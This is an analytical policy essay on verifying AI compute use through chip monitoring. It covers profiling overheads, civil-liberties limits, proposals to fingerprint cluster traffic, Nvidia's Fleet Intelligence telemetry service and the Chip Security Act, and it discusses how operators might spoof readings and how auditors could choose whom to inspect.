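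Spot checks work less well on training because the chips have to wait for each other. If the verifier profiled one random chip in every training step, the others would wait for it each time, slowing the whole job to that chip's speed. Profiling all the chips together in one step out of 1,000 would bring the average delay back down to 1.2–5.3%. A customer could also notice a job suddenly slowing to a thirteenth of its speed, and might have innocent work ready to run at such moments.

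The overhead objection therefore applies to continuous use of one profiler. It is not really an argument against invasive monitoring, since reading a customer's code takes hardly any of the chips' time and logging prompts takes little more than storage. Conversely, *Wave* reads no weights or prompts, which is why Xu and colleagues call it privacy-preserving.

### Civil liberties and the size of the cluster

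People now work, socialize and take part in politics largely through computers, so any monitoring of computation can reveal private matters. Sastry and colleagues warn that governments could misuse compute governance to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian rule. A central authority that could see all of a country's AI computing could use that information to suppress dissent, and a powerful company could try to turn the regulator against its competitors. Thieves would also target the collected data.

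Their main reply is to limit monitoring to very large installations. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. In 2024, renting enough computing power for a training run of 10^26 operations cost at least $100 million. No consumer, university laboratory or start-up would reach that scale, so a rule about such runs would not affect them.

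A size limit, which exempts small customers from monitoring, is a good reply to the fear that monthly totals will lead to general surveillance. It doesn't work for monitoring that reads content, because some of the largest clusters serve the most people. A cluster that runs a popular chatbot handles the conversations of millions of users, who don't rent chips themselves and so aren't protected by an exemption for small customers.

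The limit could also weaken over time. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, so a regulator that wants to keep covering models with that ability has to lower its threshold. If the compute needed fell by two thirds every year, a threshold of 10^26 operations would have to drop to about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years. A run of that size costs about an eightieth as much, so a rule that originally applied to a few very large companies would cover many smaller ones.

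Sastry and colleagues accept that models trained with less compute will escape compute governance, and they would rather deal with those models by other means than extend monitoring to ordinary computers. They also want regulators to review thresholds at least once a year, and laws to restrict what information a regulator can demand and from whom. Judicial review, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors and public reports would help enforce those restrictions.

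Safeguards of this kind make abuse harder in a country with independent courts, but they offer much less protection where the courts answer to the government. An engineer who designs a chip that can copy weights or log prompts can't choose which governments will use it, so the worst plausible user deserves as much attention as the intended one.

### Proposals that go further

Some researchers think that much deeper checks will be necessary. One reason is that many important rules depend on what data a model is trained on. The revoked US executive order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, but power readings can't show whether a model is being trained on genetic sequences or ordinary text. CNAS suggested that such rules might eventually require a formal check of which data a developer used. Heim and colleagues noted that one method for doing this existed,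 but it required the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier.

Shavit proposes firmware that would save snapshots of a model's weights, so that evidence would come from the chips themselves. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it produced those weights, and inspectors could then check whether the run followed the rules.

Snapshots could also settle the earlier case of the customer who claims to have trained twenty models one after another, because they would show whether each job started from the previous job's weights. But they would be extremely valuable to a thief, since a complete set taken at one moment contains all of the model's weights.

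A second reason is that a verifier may not be able to afford any misses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that fears superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, has proposed an international agreement to restrict or prohibit training above certain amounts of compute. As Rahman and Tajdari describe it, inference would remain legal, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart on monitored chips. (Rahman works at MIRI.)

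Suppose a verifier has an 87% chance of catching each disguised training run, the top of the range for Rahman and Tajdari's hardest unseen cases. If five groups try, the chance of catching all five is 0.87^5, or about 50%. An 87% chance of punishment might be enough to deter a company, but a 50% chance of catching all five groups is not enough if a single successful run could be catastrophic, as MIRI believes.

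Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent ways for states to verify an agreement. One uses security features built into the chips, two use devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. A violator would have to defeat every method in use, so no single method has to monitor everything. They cautioned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not faced serious tests, and that the whole system would need safeguards against abuse.

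#### Recording everything that enters or leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes one of the most comprehensive schemes. Its aim is to stop an operator from secretly getting the results of an undisclosed workload out of a cluster. It works as follows:

1. Devices on every wire that carries information between the cluster and the outside world calculate a hash of everything that passes.
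2. The auditor can later pick a hash and demand the original data.
3. The operator sends the data to a verification facility designed to protect its privacy. The facility can confirm that the data matches the hash and then check it against the rules.
4. A gateway on the wires removes messages that an operator could hide in the timing or electrical form of a signal, since a hash of the data would miss them.

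The operator keeps its data unless the auditor issues a challenge, and even then the data goes to the facility instead of the auditor's office. This is far less intrusive than copying everything. But the facility would receive some of the most sensitive information that a company or state has. Both sides would have to trust the people and machines inside it, and guards would have to stop anyone from carrying out a disk.

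Secure hardware could reduce the need for such trust by checking content and releasing only a yes or no. Gloria Z (2026) questions whether the hardware's security assumptions are acceptable in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. If the hardware were secure, much of the objection to reading content would disappear, because no person would read it. Citizens could still reasonably ask who wrote the program and what happens after a "no".

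Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, since they need to confirm facts about a warhead without learning how to build one. Engineers have therefore developed information barriers that reveal only what an agreement requires. Sastry and colleagues regard these barriers as a useful model. As of 2024, they thought existing techniques for monitoring workloads were probably too intrusive for states to accept from each other.

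### When a grave risk would justify more, and who would decide

Governments usually let people act and then penalise them for any harm they cause. Sastry and colleagues would impose controls in advance only for harm so great that nobody could pay for it afterwards, such as a catastrophe or a serious threat to national security. The same threshold is a sensible first condition for invasive monitoring. The risk of a chatbot giving bad tax advice would not meet it, however many people used the chatbot.

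Reading content would not necessarily reduce a danger, however large the danger is. If the concern is a secret training run, billing records and power readings might be enough to show whether one took place, without anyone opening a file. Content becomes relevant if the rule is about data or safety tests, or if external evidence is still ambiguous after an investigation.

The error rates in usage data are another reason to move in steps. In the earlier example of 10,000 installations, a good classifier flagged 402, of which 303 were innocent. If inspectors could see the code and weights at every flagged installation, about three honest companies would have to reveal their secrets for each offender.

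Suppose the regulator first asks questions and checks meters, and this clears 95% of the honest companies and wrongly clears 10% of the offenders. About 15 honest companies and 89 offenders would remain, so roughly 85% of the content inspections would fall on offenders. The percentages are invented, but the example illustrates how a few inexpensive checks could spare many honest companies a content inspection.

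Goemans and colleagues suggest a similar combination for misuse of hosted models. A content filter warning, together with a sudden rise in inference, could justify looking at selected raw logs. A legitimate purpose would be a reason not to look, since a verified security company, for example, might legitimately use a lot of computing to find flaws in software.

Within one country, a legislature could define which risks are serious enough to justify inspecting content, and a court could approve each inspection based on the regulator's evidence. The court's order should name the installation and expire on a fixed date. In an emergency, a regulator might have to preserve data before a judge could rule, but preserving data is much less intrusive than reading it. Neither the cloud provider nor the chip maker should decide alone whether to inspect content. A provider doesn't want to lose a large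 customer, and some providers compete with the companies whose models they would examine.

No court has that authority between rival states. Part of China's complaint about the H20 was that an American company, under pressure from American lawmakers, might be able to track or disable chips inside China. The United States would hardly accept the reverse. The parties to a treaty would have to agree beforehand on what evidence permits an inspection, who runs the facility that examines the data, and how each party can challenge a demand. If states can veto inspections, one could do so to hide a violation, so the treaty would also have to specify what the others may do after a refusal.

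## Chip reporting in practice under Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service already collects usage data from other companies' AI chips. Nvidia built it to help data-centre operators maintain their machines, and within a year announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to use it. The stated aim is to establish which chips those companies hold and where the chips are, but by default the software also sends Nvidia detailed readings of how hard the chips are working.

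### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves. It would monitor GPU use, settings and errors, and customers would manage the data. According to TechInformed, Reuters reported that Nvidia had also privately demonstrated a way to estimate which country a chip was in. Jacobs thought the service was unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to join.

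On 11 May 2026, Nvidia made the service generally available, free for owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre GPUs. In November, Bloomberg reported that Southeast Asian cloud companies had to enrol before becoming official Nvidia partners. Tom's Hardware noted that Nvidia had not clarified whether existing partners also had to enrol.

On 30 November, Nvidia announced a broader requirement for neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. Its stated purpose, quoted in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), is "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion". Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still where they should be.

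It is unclear which companies must comply. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* refers to "some" overseas AI cloud providers, but The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* describes no such limit. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

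Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is about six times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3, but Nvidia's cloud service alone runs on hundreds of thousands.

The requirement removes Jacobs's objection only for companies that want to keep dealing with Nvidia. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes shell companies that import GPUs legally into a third country, send them on to China and then disappear. Such a company would not install the software, and Nvidia could catch it only by noticing that chips it had sold were never enrolled.

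Fleet Intelligence should work better against dummy server shells, because they can't respond to a daily cryptographic challenge. Prosecutors in the Supermicro smuggling case alleged that the accused showed inspectors such shells and shipped the real hardware onward.

### How the service works

The main component is an agent, a small program that the customer installs on each server. Nvidia publishes its source code so that customers can check what it does. It works as follows:

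1. The customer creates an enrolment token on Nvidia's website. The agent exchanges the token for a credential that lets it send data to the service.
2. By default, the agent sends readings to Nvidia's cloud service once a minute. Most of the GPU readings come from DCGM, Nvidia's monitoring tool for large fleets.
3. Once a day by default, the agent has an Nvidia attestation service check each GPU, and the service returns a pass or a fail.
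4. The customer sees the results on a dashboard, for one machine or the whole fleet, and can set up alerts and download reports.

When the service became generally available, it supported attestation only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. H100s can already attest their firmware for confidential computing, so this is a limit of the service. For an H100, the service had only the serial number that the server's software reported.

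The service estimates location from server data and the time messages take to travel, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The timing method works because no signal travels faster than light. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a challenge and receives a signed reply 10 milliseconds later, the round trip was at most 3,000 km. The chip is therefore within 1,500 km of the server, which rules out mainland China. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of distance because a busy network can also cause a delay.

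The agent also reports the server's public IP address. This is weaker evidence of location than the time a signed reply from the chip takes to arrive. Customers may route the agent's traffic through a proxy server in another building, but a proxy can't make the signed reply arrive any sooner. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites Reuters as saying that the location estimate is about as precise as ordinary internet geolocation. This may be enough to identify a country, but not a particular building.

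### What the agent collects

Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists each item the agent sends and the reason for collecting it. The table groups the items that matter most to a verifier.

| Kind of data | Examples | What it could help a verifier establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial number of each GPU, firmware and driver versions | Whether these are the chips the company bought |
| Network addresses | Public and private IP addresses | Roughly where the server is |
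| Level of use | GPU utilization, SM activity, memory in use | Whether the chips are idle or busy |
| Arithmetic | Tensor activity, clock speed | About how many operations the chips performed |
| Memory bandwidth | Share of cycles in which the memory connection is active | Whether the job mostly moves data or mostly calculates |
| Energy | Power draw, total energy since the last driver reload | Whether the other figures are plausible |
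| Traffic between chips | Data sent over PCIe and NVLink | Whether the chips are working together |

The list includes all nine basic readings that Rahman and Tajdari used to detect training, as well as NVLink traffic, which their classifier did not have. Separate counters for tensor-core work on integers, 16-bit numbers and 64-bit numbers would reduce but not remove the uncertainty about number formats in compute accounting.

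Nvidia says the agent collects only data about the machine and its state, so prompts, code and weights stay out of the service. But at one reading a minute, each chip produces 43,200 readings of each measurement in 30 days, which is detailed enough to show when each job started and stopped.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in its customers' utilization data because it sells them chips and also runs a cloud service. A customer whose chips are idle 40% of the time would find it hard to argue that it urgently needs more. Nvidia says it collects anonymous fault data from all its customers to help predict failures. The documentation does not explain which Nvidia employees can see a named customer's utilization, or whether the sales and compliance teams may use it.

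### Utilization readings are not attested

The daily attestation covers a GPU's identity, firmware and configuration. Nvidia doesn't describe a similar signature on the utilization readings, so passing attestation doesn't confirm that those readings are accurate.

The agent's settings also treat attestation and sending readings as separate processes. Nvidia's *Configuration* lists a separate timer and switch for attestation, so a customer can turn it off and keep sending readings, or do the reverse.

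An operator who wanted to send false readings could try pointing the agent at a program that imitates DCGM and returns invented figures, because the customer sets the network address from which the agent gets its DCGM data. The operator could also modify the agent, since its source code is public. The service records the agent's version, but it relies on the agent to report it.

This is a weakness only when someone else relies on the dashboard to check the company, because a company gains nothing by falsifying the data it uses to manage its own chips.

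Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes describe an out-of-band collector, which normally means one that reads a server through a separate management controller instead of its operating system. This might let a cloud provider monitor a server without relying on a tenant's software, although the provider would still control the management controller.

Customers can also request an inventory report as a PDF signed with an Nvidia certificate, which lets a recipient confirm that nobody has edited it since it was signed. The signature applies to the report that Nvidia's service produced, so it can't show whether the data was accurate when the service received it.

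### Who can see the data and who can switch it off

The customer controls almost everything about the service. It can choose how long the service keeps the data (Nvidia, *Settings*) and give other organisations access (Nvidia, *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing*).

| Setting | Default | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data to Nvidia | Every minute | Choose any interval from one second to 24 hours |
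| Usage readings | On | Switch off all of them, or only certain groups |
| Attestation | Every 24 hours | Run it as often as every five minutes, or switch it off |
| Storage in Nvidia's service | 365 days | Choose a different period |
| Access for other organisations | None | Invite its cloud provider or another organisation |

A customer can invite its cloud provider to Fleet Intelligence and give it a special role to help it fix faults. This role shows slightly more hardware detail than an ordinary viewer sees. The customer could also choose to use this feature to give a regulator or an independent auditor access.

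Nvidia's sample configuration leaves out the agent's DCGM profiling component, whose readings include tensor activity, the most useful figure for compute accounting. An honest company might copy the sample unchanged, so a verifier couldn't treat the missing readings as suspicious.

Customers can also stop all reporting from a server with a single command, according to Nvidia's *Usage*. The command removes the server's credentials, and reporting stays off until the customer enrols the server again. Another option writes the data to local files instead of sending it to Nvidia.

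These controls suit an optional product, but it is unclear how many will remain for companies required to use it. Nvidia has not said publicly whether a neocloud must leave the usage readings on, how often its chips must report, or how long the service must keep the records. If the purpose is only to verify identity and location, a company could reasonably ask to switch off the usage readings, which the software already allows.

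The requirement also complicates Nvidia's position on monitoring. In its essay against back doors, the company accepted software that customers choose to use but objected to permanent controls that they can't remove. A neocloud can still remove the agent, but doing so may put its supply of chips at risk.

### A rule about users as well as places

The US remote-access rule in force since 19 November 2026 has a licence limit on the computing power a data centre provides to Chinese companies, so who uses a chip matters as well as where it is. The limit is roughly the computing power of 750 H100s.

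Suppose a Malaysian company has enrolled 5,000 H100s. It rents 600 to the subsidiary of a Chinese firm in January and 900 in February. The February rental exceeds the limit, but every chip is still genuine and in the right building. If the extra 300 chips had been idle, their power draw would rise, as it would for any new tenant. Only the company's contracts and identity checks could establish who the tenant was.

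Martin reports that exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where the US government sees a higher risk of diversion. One of Nvidia's resellers told him that customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced more compliance requirements. The reseller would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval.

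Nvidia said it would implement the rule worldwide and asked Congress to give it explicit legal authority. The House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would help. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, the bill would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled chips when that access could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

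Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has set a requirement of its own that non-Chinese customers account for at least 51% of the computing a cloud provider sells. Usage data could help check this, but Nvidia would first have to define what it is measuring.

Suppose a provider rents 1,900 chips to Chinese customers and 2,100 identical chips to others. By number of chips, 52.5% of its business is outside China, so it complies. But if the Chinese customers' chips are busy 80% of the time and the others 40%, 36% of the busy chip-hours are outside China. Fleet Intelligence could supply the readings for the second calculation, but the provider would still have to say which customer was using which server.

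### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of location checking a legal requirement. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported advanced chips. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern".

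This core requirement covers where a chip has gone, not its utilization or type of workload. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware, or a physical measure such as regular on-site audits. It can also be a company attestation, which is a firm's own statement rather than a signature from hardware.

Rehman objects mainly that the audits only have to be periodic. A company that knows when the inspectors are coming can move hardware before they arrive, so random visits would work better. Rehman also considers the one-year deadline too long, whereas the original bill allowed 180 days.

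The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff's statements were not in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require location checks from neoclouds is better evidence that such checks are feasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

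Cost doesn't look like a serious obstacle either. Transformer cites an estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, that checking locations by timing would take 100 to 500 servers around the world, at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year.

As of 5 December 2026, Congress was close to passing the Act. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last of the congressional leaders whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. People familiar with the negotiations said the text had changed very little. Congress still had to pass the whole bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it.

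If the Act passes, Fleet Intelligence would be an obvious candidate for the required mechanism, because the Act allows the mechanism to be software. A law about location could then lead more operators to install an agent that collects usage data by default. The Commerce Department could prevent this by requiring only the fields that identify and locate a chip. If it also wanted utilization data, it would be better to ask Congress openly for that power than to acquire the data through a default setting.

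### Checking a claim with Fleet Intelligence data

The data could already support some claims from companies that have no reason to lie. If a company said that 2,000 enrolled GPUs were idle all month, their energy and tensor activity readings should match. Nvidia could also estimate how many operations a busy cluster performed, using the method that Pedersen and colleagues tested on Nvidia's own machines, because the agent collects both tensor activity and clock speed. One reading a minute should be enough to estimate a monthly average, but not to catch short bursts.

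The default data is much less suitable for distinguishing training from inference. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used one reading a second and relied on patterns within 30-second windows. At the default rate of one reading a minute, half the windows would contain a single reading and the other half none. Customers can set the agent to take readings every second, but somebody would have to test a classifier on that data before relying on it.

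A dishonest company is a harder problem, because the new requirement applies to the companies under suspicion. A cloud provider that secretly serves too many Chinese customers would run the agent itself and could alter the readings. A tenant that controls the whole server could also alter them. In either case, Nvidia or a regulator would need an independent record to check the readings against, such as power meter data from the building.

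A reliable check would require at least three changes. Nvidia would have to lock the settings so that a company couldn't leave out tensor activity or delete its records after a week. A protected monitor would have to take and sign the readings, which would require new firmware or additional hardware. To enforce a rule about users, someone would also have to link each server to a customer whose identity the provider had verified.

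### Choosing whom to audit

Fleet Intelligence is closer to being useful for choosing audits. It can already show that a chip has failed attestation, has stopped reporting, or appears to be in the wrong location. Each is a good reason to ask the operator about it, and none requires utilization data.

The most common of these signals would be a chip that stops reporting, usually for an innocent reason. If 1% of the 100,000 enrolled GPUs were offline for repairs on an ordinary day, 1,000 chips would not be reporting, which is more than the 750 or so that count as significant under the remote-access rule. The service can automatically remove machines that have not reported for a long time, and it records the removals. An auditor could use that record to ask where the machines went.

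Software faults can also produce false alarms. Nvidia fixed a bug that made the service report duplicate serial numbers for GB200 GPUs. The duplicates might well have led an inspector to suspect a counterfeit.

Usage data could help a regulator choose which companies to audit by revealing sudden changes in activity. For example, a company that declared a small chatbot service might take 3,000 chips from nearly idle to full power for two months. That would justify a phone call even if some of the readings were unreliable. An operator could still avoid attention by reporting low activity, so a regulator would also need to make some random visits.

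Customers can already set alerts for unusually low utilization, so adding one for unusually high utilization would not be a large technical step. However, there is no rule about who would receive such an alert. Nvidia has said that export officials will be able to audit chips' identity and location, but it hasn't announced that they will get utilization data or explained on what grounds they could request it. Nvidia is also unlikely to have a reason to report its own customers unless the law requires it.

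A regulator would not need the minute-by-minute data for this purpose. The service could calculate each company's monthly chip-hours, energy use and estimated operations, and put them in a signed report like the one it already offers for inventory. The company could see the report before the regulator did and explain anything odd. Nvidia would still hold the detailed readings, so reporting only monthly totals would protect the company's secrets from the regulator but not from Nvidia.
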